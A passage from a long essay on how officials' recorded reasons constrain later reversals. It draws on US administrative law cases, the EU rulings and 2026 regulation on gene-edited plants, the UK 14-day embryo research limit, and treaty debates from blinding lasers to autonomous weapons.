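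The rule also keeps agencies from saying little in order to stay free later, as Schauer noticed courts doing. If an agency gives no grounds for an order, a reviewing court will probably set it aside. But the doctrine doesn't cover the president, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the main statute on judicial review. No court could have used the doctrine to hold Richard Nixon to his reasons for renouncing biological weapons.

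### The seat belt reversal

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in restraints that work without the passenger doing anything. Carmakers could use either airbags or automatic seat belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the person sitting down. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the rule before any carmaker had to comply.

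NHTSA still held the same view of the technology. It had expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. NHTSA therefore doubted that the rule would get many more people to wear belts, and no longer thought it justified its cost of about $1 billion. It also feared that a costly and useless device would turn the public against later safety rules. Insurance companies sued.

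In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, Justice Byron White (1983) wrote that an agency that withdraws a rule owes a fuller explanation than one that never acted, because it is reversing its own judgement about how best to carry out the law. He rejected the carmakers' argument that withdrawing a rule is like never having made one, which courts hardly review.

White then compared NHTSA's explanation for the withdrawal with its earlier findings. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious answer was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA had called effective in 1977 and again in 1981. Yet NHTSA never discussed requiring airbags alone in its statement. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but White refused to consider them because NHTSA had not given them itself. All nine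 justices agreed on this part.

The justices split five to four over automatic seat belts. Surveys had found that 84 per cent of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts wore them, compared with 34 per cent in Rabbits with ordinary belts. NHTSA replied that the Rabbits with automatic belts had an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the belt was on, and that their buyers were not typical. Chevettes sold in 1980 had no interlock, yet belt use still rose from 31 to 70 per cent with automatic belts, which seems to weaken that reply. White nevertheless left NHTSA to interpret the surveys. He objected that it had ignored inertia, because a driver who forgets to fasten an ordinary belt is unprotected, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it.

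NHTSA had also rejected non-detachable belts, partly because people might fear being trapped after a crash. But in 1978 it had approved a belt of this kind from General Motors, satisfied that passengers could get out easily. White wrote that NHTSA could change its view but had to explain why.

William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this part, thought the explanation about detachable belts was adequate. He linked the change to the election of a president from another party, which he called "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. This is close to Schauer's point that voters often elect presidents to change course. The majority did not deny this, but they required the new officials to address their predecessors' findings, which officials can do and still reach the opposite conclusion.

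The Court sent the matter back without restoring the rule, so NHTSA could have tried to withdraw it again with better reasons. Instead, according to a chronology by LSU Law, the department issued a new rule in 1984 under Secretary Elizabeth Dole. It required automatic belts or airbags in all cars after 1989, unless enough states passed seat belt laws. A later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice describes automatic protection as compulsory in the front seats of all new cars. Dole and the insurers, who went on suing, may deserve some credit, but without the ruling, the 1981 withdrawal would have stood. This is much better evidence that a record can constrain a government than the British argument over CS, because the government's own earlier findings hindered something it wanted to do.

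### Contradicting old findings and adding new reasons

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court was fairly lenient about how much more an agency must say when it reverses itself. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had for years tolerated a single swear word on air. In 2004 it decided that one could be enough for a penalty, and it applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had already broadcast. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Commission had explained itself well enough. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy, give good reasons and believe the new policy is better, but it need not prove to a court that the new policy is better.

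The justices said that a new policy needs a more detailed justification when it rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old policy, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. An official who halts a technology and records a finding that it is dangerous therefore leaves successors with more to explain if they reverse the decision than an official who records only a preference for caution. To lift the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, for example, the agency that imposed it would have to address whatever it found at the time.

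*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows what can happen when officials add reasons for a decision too late. In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation. They had come to the United States as children, without legal status. Duke relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was illegal. A judge found this explanation inadequate but gave the department a chance to expand on it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, stood by the 2017 decision and added policy reasons.

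The Supreme Court refused to consider the additional reasons, again by five to four. Nielsen could have made a new decision on new grounds, but she had chosen to defend the old one, so she could only elaborate on the reasons Duke had given. Those reasons then failed much as NHTSA's had. The attorney general had objected to the benefits that came with the programme, such as work permits, and Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without them. She had also ignored how much people depended on the programme.

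Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on later reasons is meant to stop lawyers from inventing them, whereas Nielsen was the head of the agency. He had a point, because the law called for her judgement. The majority answered that if an agency can keep adding reasons, its critics have nothing fixed to challenge. The department was free to start again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done after 1943, but a government with a fixed term can run out of time to do so. The administration left office in January 2021 without having ended the programme.

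All four cases give legal force to something like the presumption in Schauer's account of giving reasons, which is weaker than stare decisis.

### A recital about older plant-breeding methods

European judges have instead used a recorded rationale to decide what a law covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) requires anyone who wants to release a genetically modified organism (GMO) to first assess the risks and obtain consent, and later to label and trace any product. Article 3 exempts organisms made by techniques listed in an annex, including mutagenesis, which alters an organism's own genes without adding foreign ones.

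The annex sets no cut-off date for new kinds of mutagenesis. But in recital 17, one of the numbered statements that open the Directive, the legislators explained that they exempted techniques that had "conventionally been used in a number of applications" and had "a long safety record". Breeders had produced random mutations for decades by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals. CRISPR, the best-known tool for changing the genome at a chosen point, came later. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) dates CRISPR's description by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna to 2012.

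The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups asked the French government to end its exemption for mutagenesis and ban herbicide-tolerant rapeseed bred that way. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-528/16. Advocate General Michal Bobek, whose role was to advise the Court before it ruled, favoured a broad exemption. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), he considered organisms obtained by mutagenesis exempt in principle, though member states may regulate them. He argued that the word should cover every technique understood as mutagenesis at the time of the case, "including any new ones", as FeedNavigator's *New plant breeding techniques should be exempt from GMO regulation* (2018) quoted him.

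Testbiotech (2018), a German institute that campaigns for strict regulation, argued the opposite in a legal dossier. It wrote that, apart from some kinds of cell fusion, only mutagenesis by radiation or chemicals had a long safety record in 2001, so recital 17 would have no effect unless it limited the exemption to those methods. It added that the recital had already appeared in the 1990 law that the Directive replaced.

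On 25 July 2018 the Court adopted the stricter reading. It exempted only mutagenesis methods that met the description in recital 17, and applied the full rules to methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. In effect, it used the stated reason for the exemption as the test for which methods qualified.

Michael Stewart could stretch the old reason for exempting smoke to cover CS because it concerned how harmful a substance is. A long safety record, by contrast, depends on a technique's history, so a new technique cannot have one, however harmless it may be. Recital 17 therefore excluded future inventions from its exemption, even though nobody in 1990 had gene editing in mind.

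The recital probably did not decide the case on its own, but without it the judges would have had trouble finding any line in the text between old and new mutagenesis, even if they already wanted that result. They also relied on the Directive's precautionary purpose and thought the new methods might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes. Bobek read the same recital and reached the opposite conclusion, so it did not compel the ruling. The Court had also held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. The ruling's defenders can reply that the Court was interpreting an unclear word, not departing from a provision.

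Many scientists were appalled. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Jansson, a researcher who had grown a gene-edited cabbage, as saying "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." Critics also thought the distinction was irrational, because irradiation is exempt even though it scatters unknown mutations through a plant's genome, while a single deliberate change needs a full assessment. The legislators had justified the exemption by experience with the older methods, though a justification based on precision would have favoured the newer ones.

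The law firm Bristows suggested that newer methods might qualify for the exemption once they had been used more and had a longer safety record. Most of that experience would have had to come from outside Europe, since the ruling made releases in Europe slow and expensive. In 2023 the Court decided a narrower question, holding that random mutagenesis does not lose the exemption merely because it is applied to plant cells grown in the laboratory. That helped breeders who used variations on old methods, but not those who used CRISPR.

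### The new rules on gene-edited plants

The EU eventually replaced the test. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants with targeted mutations and plants with added genes from species they could cross with. It classifies them by the result of the editing and gives little weight to the history of the method.

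Category 1 covers edited plants that could also occur in nature or come from conventional breeding. An edit may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, or delete any number. Breeders may make at most three such edits in any one protein-coding sequence, and at most 20 genetic changes of all kinds for each basic set of chromosomes. They may also insert longer sequences from related plants, under certain conditions. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GMO rules, although its seeds must be labelled "NGT-1". All other edited plants fall into category 2 and remain subject to a modified version of those rules.

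The legislators recorded a new set of reasons in 70 recitals, and challengers may later use some of them against the regulation. The legislators excluded herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1 because growing them badly can produce resistant weeds. But they acknowledged that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", so the reason applies equally to conventionally bred plants, which the regulation does not restrict. A group like the Confédération paysanne could now quote the EU's own words against the rapeseed it originally complained about. The legislators also barred category 1 plants from organic farming, but only on the grounds that the matter "requires further consideration". Supporters of gene editing can argue that this reason will no longer apply once the matter has been considered.

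According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules govern these plants. A breeder with a gene-edited cabbage in late 2026 is therefore in the same position as in 2018, except that the breeder now knows when it will end.

### Preambles and negotiating records in treaties

International law also has rules for using recorded reasons to interpret treaties. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), interpreters must read a treaty's terms in good faith and give them their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, so interpreters must consider a statement like the 1868 one about useless suffering. Under Article 32, negotiating records carry less weight than reasons published in the treaty. Interpreters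 may use these records to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the ordinary method leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or produces an absurd result.

A preamble with two purposes gives less guidance than one with a single purpose. In 2014 the International Court of Justice interpreted an exemption for scientific research in the 1946 whaling convention. The convention's preamble endorsed both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry, and the Court concluded that it justified neither a narrow nor a broad reading of the exemption. Japan lost because of how it had designed its research programme. The Court could rule only because Australia and Japan had both accepted its authority, which states in a dispute over weapons often refuse to do.

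### What it takes for a legislature to override

A legislature can undo any of these rulings without having to respect its own earlier reasons. In *State Farm*, Justice White refused to give agencies the deference that courts give to statutes. On this view, recorded reasons bind only bodies subordinate to the legislature.

The objection is correct about authority, but it leaves out the effort an override takes. In the early 1970s the Department of Transportation let carmakers install seat belt interlocks in place of automatic restraints. Most did, and drivers hated them. Congress acted quickly, banning any requirement for interlocks in 1974, the year after the first cars with them appeared. It was much less decisive about airbags and automatic belts, which few people had encountered. It declined to veto the rule in 1977. In 1979 a large majority of the House voted to cut off funds unless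 buyers could choose ordinary belts, and in 1980 majorities in both houses supported requiring some airbags, in a bill that never became law. White gave these votes no weight because only a statute could settle whether NHTSA might withdraw the rule. The day before his opinion, the Court had ruled in *INS v. Chadha* against the kind of veto that Congress had reserved for itself in 1974. Since then Congress has had to pass a law to block an agency, which takes the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

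In the EU, overriding the 2018 ruling took much longer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Court of Justice rules in C-528/16 |
| November 2019 | EU governments ask the Commission for a study |
| 2021 | The study finds GMO law unfit for some gene-edited plants |
| 2023 | The Commission proposes a regulation |
| April 2024 | Parliament adopts its position |
| April 2026 | The Council, which represents governments, adopts its position |
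| June 2026 | Parliament approves the Council's text |
| July 2028 | The new rules begin to apply |

The process will have taken eight days less than ten years. The law also needed broad support. Only the Commission could propose it, and the Council had to approve it by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In February 2024 Parliament agreed its negotiating position by 307 votes to 263. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records the final approval at second reading, when opponents would have needed a majority of all members to stop the text.

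Until the Court ruled, either side might have had to seek a new law. The ruling meant that only the supporters of gene editing needed one, so their opponents could win by delaying it. The recital helped decide which rules applied during the ten-year delay, but it did not cause all of it. Governments had reasons other than the ruling to move slowly, including a long argument over patents.

The override is also incomplete, because the new regulation leaves out animals, fungi and microorganisms. The legislators wrote that the available knowledge about them is more limited. Regnault-Roger and colleagues list the lack of a route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's remaining limitations. A company that edits a bacterium for release into European soil still needs consent under the 2001 Directive, and no date has been set to change this.

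## The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law on embryo research states its limit in days, so it leaves less to interpret than the unclear exemption that European judges faced in the case on gene-edited plants. Since 1990 it has banned growing a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Many other countries adopted the same limit. For about 25 years the limit did not restrict research in practice, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. Now that some can, official advisers want to extend it to 28 or 30 days.

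### Where the number came from

The 14-day limit first appeared in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), in which the Ethics Advisory Board told the US health department that research on embryos was acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation. The National Academies later summarised the board's middle position as the view that an embryo deserves profound respect, but not necessarily the full rights of a person. The board chose 14 days because an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb by then. The United States never put the limit into law, though scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

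In 1982, four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report, recommended making it a crime to grow an embryo beyond 14 days. The committee arrived at the same limit as the Americans but for a different reason. At about two weeks, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. The committee regarded the streak as the beginning of a definite individual, and members of Parliament later added that an embryo can no longer split into twins after that point. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983.

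The committee could have chosen a different limit. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thought 17 days might be suitable, because early neural development begins then. The committee also noted that utilitarians might care more about the beginnings of the central nervous system, at 22 or 23 days, or about the first capacity for pain, with the limit set a few days earlier to be safe.

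Mary Warnock acknowledged that convenience played a part in choosing the number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that it was "not arbitrary in the sense that we drew it out of a hat", but that the law needed a clear limit and "everyone can count up to 14". The primitive streak was a reason to stop at around two weeks, and inspectors could check a limit set in days against a laboratory's records.

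The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest. Before then, the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, may license research for approved purposes. After that, it cannot license any research, however valuable the results might be, and only Parliament can change the limit.

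Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council, writes in the 2017 collection that people have never agreed on why the primitive streak matters morally. They didn't need to, because legislators could vote for the same limit for incompatible reasons. When members worried about experiments on embryos that could feel, the limit also let ministers answer that nobody was asking them to approve such research.

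### A limit that nobody could reach

In 1990 laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only five or six days. PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, has described the limit in that period as "distinctly theoretical". In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for about two weeks and destroyed them at the limit (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025).

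The bioethicist Anna Smajdor suspects that the limit was never a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggests that it may only have been a signal to the public that some things were off limits to scientists, and points out that scientists began asking for an extension once they could use one. She is right about the first 26 years, when nobody could break the limit and obeying it was therefore no evidence that it constrained anyone. The original bargain was very good for researchers, who gained legal permission for work that many people wanted to ban outright and gave up nothing they could then do. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 made a similar concession when they accepted the ban on gas shells.

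The years since 2016 are better evidence. The Cambridge team would have faced criminal penalties for going past 14 days, but no American statute required the Rockefeller team to stop there. It may have stopped because professional guidelines prohibited going further, or because journals might have refused the results. Even so, its scientists were observing a limit that came from an advisory report and that their own country had never enacted. Agreeing on the limit early probably helped. By the time it began to restrict research, it was familiar to the public and written into law in several countries, so anyone who wanted to go further had to argue for a change.

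### The proposals for 28 and 30 days

The first major change came from scientists. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which issues guidelines for the field, took growing embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities, BBC Science Focus reported. It set no new time limit and left projects to case-by-case review. Kathy Niakan, who helped draft the guidelines, told reporters that "this is not a green light", because such work would still be illegal in many places, according to Courthouse News.

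The British regulator, the HFEA, preferred to keep a fixed limit, and in late 2024 it recommended extending it to 28 days. Each team would have to justify the time it requested. Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, explained that scientists know little about the "black box" between day 14 and day 28. After about 28 days, they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and terminations. The regulator also thought it ethical to learn as much as possible from every donated embryo. PET (2024) reported Thompson's confirmation that Parliament would also have to remove or change the Act's reference to the primitive streak. That reference makes the reason for the old limit part of the law, so legislators can't extend the limit without addressing it.

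On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) found a strong case for allowing embryo research up to a maximum of 30 days. Each project that continued past day 14 would have its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The council hopes the research will lead to fewer miscarriages, more successful IVF and a better understanding of developmental conditions. Nobody knows yet whether Parliament will act on the recommendation.

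More than 200 people took part in the council's public dialogue. According to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), 129 of them, from 21 groups, joined community discussions. About 100 others, who broadly reflected the British population, met six times in February and March 2026. The organisers did not ask for a vote. Most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, and they thought research must stop before an embryo could feel pain. The dialogue therefore supports a fixed limit more clearly than it supports a limit of 30 days. A 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people found that 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days and 19 per cent favoured keeping it at 14.

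### Comparing the reasons

| Reason for stopping | Limit it supports |
|---|---|
| A definite individual begins | About 14 days |
| Early neural development begins | 17 days |
| The central nervous system begins | A few days before day 22 |
| Scientists can get tissue elsewhere | About 28 days |
| The neural tube has closed | 28 to 30 days |
| The embryo may soon feel pain | Around 56 days or later |

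The 14-day limit was justified by reasons concerning the embryo, but the main reason for a 28-day limit is that researchers cannot learn certain things in any other way. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, Greely (2022) openly proposed basing the limit on research need, which would put it at four or five weeks. But this need changes. Donated tissue is already hard to obtain, and if it proves inadequate for studying the sixth week of development, the same reason will justify a longer limit.

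The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, also provides a biological reason for a limit. In *Human embryo research*, published in Nature, De Los Angeles, Benvenisty, Deng and colleagues (2025) argued for 28 days. In extracts published by Briefly, they treat the tube's closure as a visible stopping point and say that the processes researchers could study before then occur before neurons and sensations arise. This is the same kind of reason as the one based on the primitive streak. The Nuffield Council's working group added two days, for a limit of 30, to improve the chance of observing the last stage of closure, as 许 (2026) explained in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*. Those two days serve a different purpose from the safety margin the committee discussed in 1984, which would have stopped research before a given event in the embryo.

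Either new limit would allow research past the point when the nervous system begins to form, which the Warnock Committee had considered as a possible limit. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist who supports the extension, says that 30 days is still long before an embryo could feel pain. That makes 30 days easier to accept but does not explain why the limit should be 30, since a limit some days later would also be long before an embryo could feel pain. The working group considered 56 days, the usual boundary between an embryo and a fetus, but found less public support for it.

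In Horty's reason model, the Warnock Committee's original limit meant ranking the beginning of an individual above the benefits of research, and an extension would reverse that ranking. The committee recommended a criminal ban even though it knew that some people wanted to study abnormal development in older embryos. This weakens a reply that supporters of an extension might make, that the benefits were hypothetical in 1984 and are now within reach. The HFEA avoids reversing the ranking by appealing to a broader reason, the embryo's "special status", which it holds is consistent with research after 14 days. That may be a fair account of the 1990 compromise, but it omits the committee's stated reason for choosing day 14.

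Smajdor objects that the benefits are speculative and that the scientists who promise them stand to gain most from the change. The American bioethicist Ben Hurlbut accepts that the experiments would probably lead to discoveries, but denies that this justifies removing an ethical boundary. He points out that nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living volunteer's brain, even if the volunteer agrees and the knowledge would certainly be valuable. His comparison will persuade only people who already think a four-week embryo has something like a volunteer's claim to protection. But it shows that the needs of research can't justify a limit on their own, because they have to be weighed against whatever the embryo is owed.

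### Whether a line that has moved will move again

Opponents have long warned that each permission will make the next one harder to refuse. *Slippery Slopes*, a 1985 article by Schauer, analysed such arguments. People who make them usually accept that the proposed step might be harmless in itself, so they need to explain why taking it makes a worse step more likely. Schauer thought the danger was greater when a rule's wording was vague or when later officials might not understand a subtle distinction. A limit in days avoids both problems because the number is clear, but a legislature can still change it.

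In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), another American legal scholar, Eugene Volokh, described how one decision can lead to another. The first decision may make the second easier. Laboratories that had learned to grow embryos for 30 days would have the equipment to try 35, and could show Parliament results instead of only hopes. Legal permission can also change attitudes, because many people take the law as a guide to what is right. And since people pay little attention to small changes, a series of them can add up to a change that no one would have accepted all at once. This is a particular problem for a proposal in the journal *Science*, described by PET, to extend the limit by two or three days at a time.

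The history of the limit gives some support to both sides. Montgomery reports that critics see a classic slippery slope, because scientists wanted the limit relaxed as soon as it began to restrict them. But Parliament has loosened much of the surrounding law without changing the limit. Researchers may now use embryos for more purposes, clinics may store them for up to 55 years, and since 2015 doctors have been able to alter them to prevent mitochondrial disease. This is weak evidence that the limit can resist pressure, because for most of that time nobody could have used a longer limit.

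The 2025 Nuffield briefing describes one reply to the slippery-slope argument, that the limit is a fence where society stops to consider whether to go on. Moving the limit after a long review would still leave a limit in place. Montgomery thought any replacement would need a compelling scientific case and would have to be clear enough to assure Parliament that it was not approving more than it intended. If Parliament also recorded why it had stopped at the new point, later campaigners would have to answer that reason, much as the HFEA now has to address the primitive streak as a reason for the current limit.

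A new limit could hold on those terms, but the reasons offered so far do not justify 30 days very well. The public's clearest objection is to research on embryos that might feel pain, which would not rule out research until weeks later, and the need for research does not end at any particular stage. The closing of the neural tube would be a stronger reason, provided that Parliament presented it as the point where research must stop. Otherwise the 30-day limit would rest mostly on being a convenient number to agree on, as the 14-day limit partly did.

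### Embryo models

Researchers can now also make embryo models from stem cells. These models imitate some features of early development, but scientists still have to check findings from them against real embryos. British law does not explicitly cover the models, and Thompson describes the law's definition of an embryo as vague and arguably inadequate.

The 14-day count is of little use for embryo models. It starts when somebody begins to create an embryo, but a model need not start from a fertilised egg or go through the normal stages in order, so within days it may have features of a much older embryo. The primitive streak is no better as a marker if researchers can build a model that never forms one.

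The reasons behind the limit also conflict over whether embryo models need one. If embryos matter because they could become people, which Thompson calls their defining feature, a model that could never become a baby needs no limit, however closely it resembles an embryo. If the concern is pain, any model with a sufficiently developed nervous system needs a limit, whether or not it could become a baby. Parliament could leave this disagreement unresolved in 1990 because people on each side could accept the same limit for ordinary embryos. For models, it would have to choose between the reasons or combine them. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) is about which features of a model matter morally, and Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for deciding this.

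Judges might rule that the Act covers some models, since earlier litigation over cloning suggests that they try to fit new techniques into the existing scheme. Parliament can also extend the definition of an embryo by regulation. In 2024 the Nuffield Council recommended starting with softer forms of oversight and legislating later, possibly with different rules from those for embryos. For now, a British laboratory must destroy an embryo by day 14, while a voluntary code of practice governs its work on models.

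## Applying one technology's precedent to another

British lawmakers may have to decide whether a limit written for embryos should also cover embryo-like models. Campaigners and officials often go further and try to apply a decision about one technology to a quite different one. They name features that both technologies share, claim that those features explain the first decision, and deny that the differences matter. Shared features are easy to name, but it is much harder to show that they, rather than something peculiar to the old case, persuaded people the first time.

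### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

In 1995 China and the United States were developing laser weapons to damage soldiers' eyesight. That October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, adopted Protocol IV. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. This wording avoids a loophole in the 1899 ban on gas shells, which covered only shells whose "sole object" was to spread gas. The protocol does not ban developing or making blinding lasers.

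Protocol IV has no preamble, so readers must look for its reasons in the negotiating records. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* draws on these and on reports of expert meetings the ICRC held between 1989 and 1991. Speakers called deliberate blinding abhorrent and socially unacceptable, and the European Union spoke of avoiding unnecessary suffering, the principle set out in 1868. Others feared the weapons would spread. The ICRC told delegates that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts expected terrorists and repressive governments to acquire them.

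Some speakers relied on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers a case. The clause suits new weapons because they rarely have a treaty of their own.

Several delegates also explained why states should act before anyone used the weapon. Chile wanted to prevent the misery rather than remedy it afterwards. China said this was the first time in history that states had prohibited an inhumane weapon before its use. This claim overlooked the ban on gas shells, but Human Rights Watch repeated it in 2020.

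The ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept because it allowed other military lasers. The United States had invested in blinding lasers, but it agreed to join the consensus as long as it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling enemy optical equipment. The European Union, Japan, Italy and the Czech Republic also wanted to protect other military lasers. Sweden, which had proposed the ban, said it would not restrict laser technology in general, since no modern army, including its own, would accept that. The ICRC's experts gave rich countries another reason to agree by predicting that their monopoly on the weapon would last 20 or 30 years at most.

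The conditions that states attached to the protocol explain why no military power blocked it. The humanitarian reasons don't explain this, though they may well have been sincere. This matters for anyone who wants to use the protocol as a precedent, because a new case can share all the humanitarian reasons and still lack the feature that made agreement possible.

### From lasers to autonomous weapons

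In *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 paper addressed to CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The paper recommended that states agree to begin formal negotiations in December 2016 and finish within a year or two.

They listed five concerns that critics had raised about both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: conflict with the Martens Clause, danger to civilians, the risk of proliferation, unclear law, and the need to protect legitimate technology. On proliferation, they cited an open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also pointed out that the laser ban had not held back laser eye surgery, and argued that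 a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted armed drones.

The negotiations over blinding lasers are most useful to supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty as an example of what states did when the law was unclear. Some governments say that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, so no treaty is necessary. In 1995 India and Sweden thought blinding lasers were already illegal and Argentina thought no law covered them, but all three wanted a protocol. Sweden had argued the year before that a general principle is not enough when states need a definite answer about a new weapon. So a government can believe that existing law is adequate in principle and still have a reason to support a specific ban.

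Human Rights Watch also acknowledged several differences.

| | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main moral objection | The injury | A machine decides whom to kill |
| Legal rule most at risk | No unnecessary suffering | Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians |
| Breadth | One type of weapon | A broad class |
| Likely effect on warfare | Modest | Possibly revolutionary |

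In its view, these differences make a ban more urgent, because autonomous weapons could start an arms race and harm far more people. That is a good argument, but it rests on danger rather than precedent. Autonomous weapons can be worse than blinding lasers and also harder to ban, since armies want them for the same reason that critics fear them. In Horty's terms, their military value is a new factor against a ban, which an opponent can use to distinguish the laser decision.

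The conditions attached to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers support the opponents of a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. An army that gave up blinding lasers could still use lasers to aim, but one that gave up weapons that choose their own targets would lose the capability it wanted. For instance, if an enemy jammed the radio link to its drones, the remote-controlled drones that Human Rights Watch would still allow would be no substitute.

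In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof gave another reason to treat autonomous weapons differently. By her definition armies already had them, and she expected states to be unwilling to give up lawful weapons that were uniquely effective. Human Rights Watch had assumed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Their disagreement was partly about definition, but later events have supported Crootof's view. By November 2026 activists themselves were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is still time to act before such weapons become widespread, but the precedent of a ban adopted before any use is becoming less persuasive.

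Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) relied on a wider range of treaties. It conceded that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon, and it put more emphasis on human control. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them, but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The banned mines resemble autonomous weapons more closely than lasers do, because the objection in both cases is that nobody decides at the moment of attack who will be hit.

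Human Rights Watch also cited a United Nations resolution that described the effects of chemical and biological weapons as often uncontrollable, much as Nixon had described germ weapons in 1969. The comparison with autonomous weapons is weaker here because "control" means something different in each case. An epidemic is uncontrollable because it spreads, but a drone that picks its own target may do exactly what its designers intended.

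### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

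Delegates spent the last two days arguing over a few words. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had emerged as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", although few people seemed to know what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions, although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase was gone.

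A group of government experts now has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide later whether to make it binding. In 2028 a campaigner will be able to quote this mandate as proof that states agreed to draft something, but not that they thought any autonomous weapon should be illegal. Schauer's point about giving reasons also applies to wording, because a government that wants to keep its future choices open has a motive to agree only to vague text.

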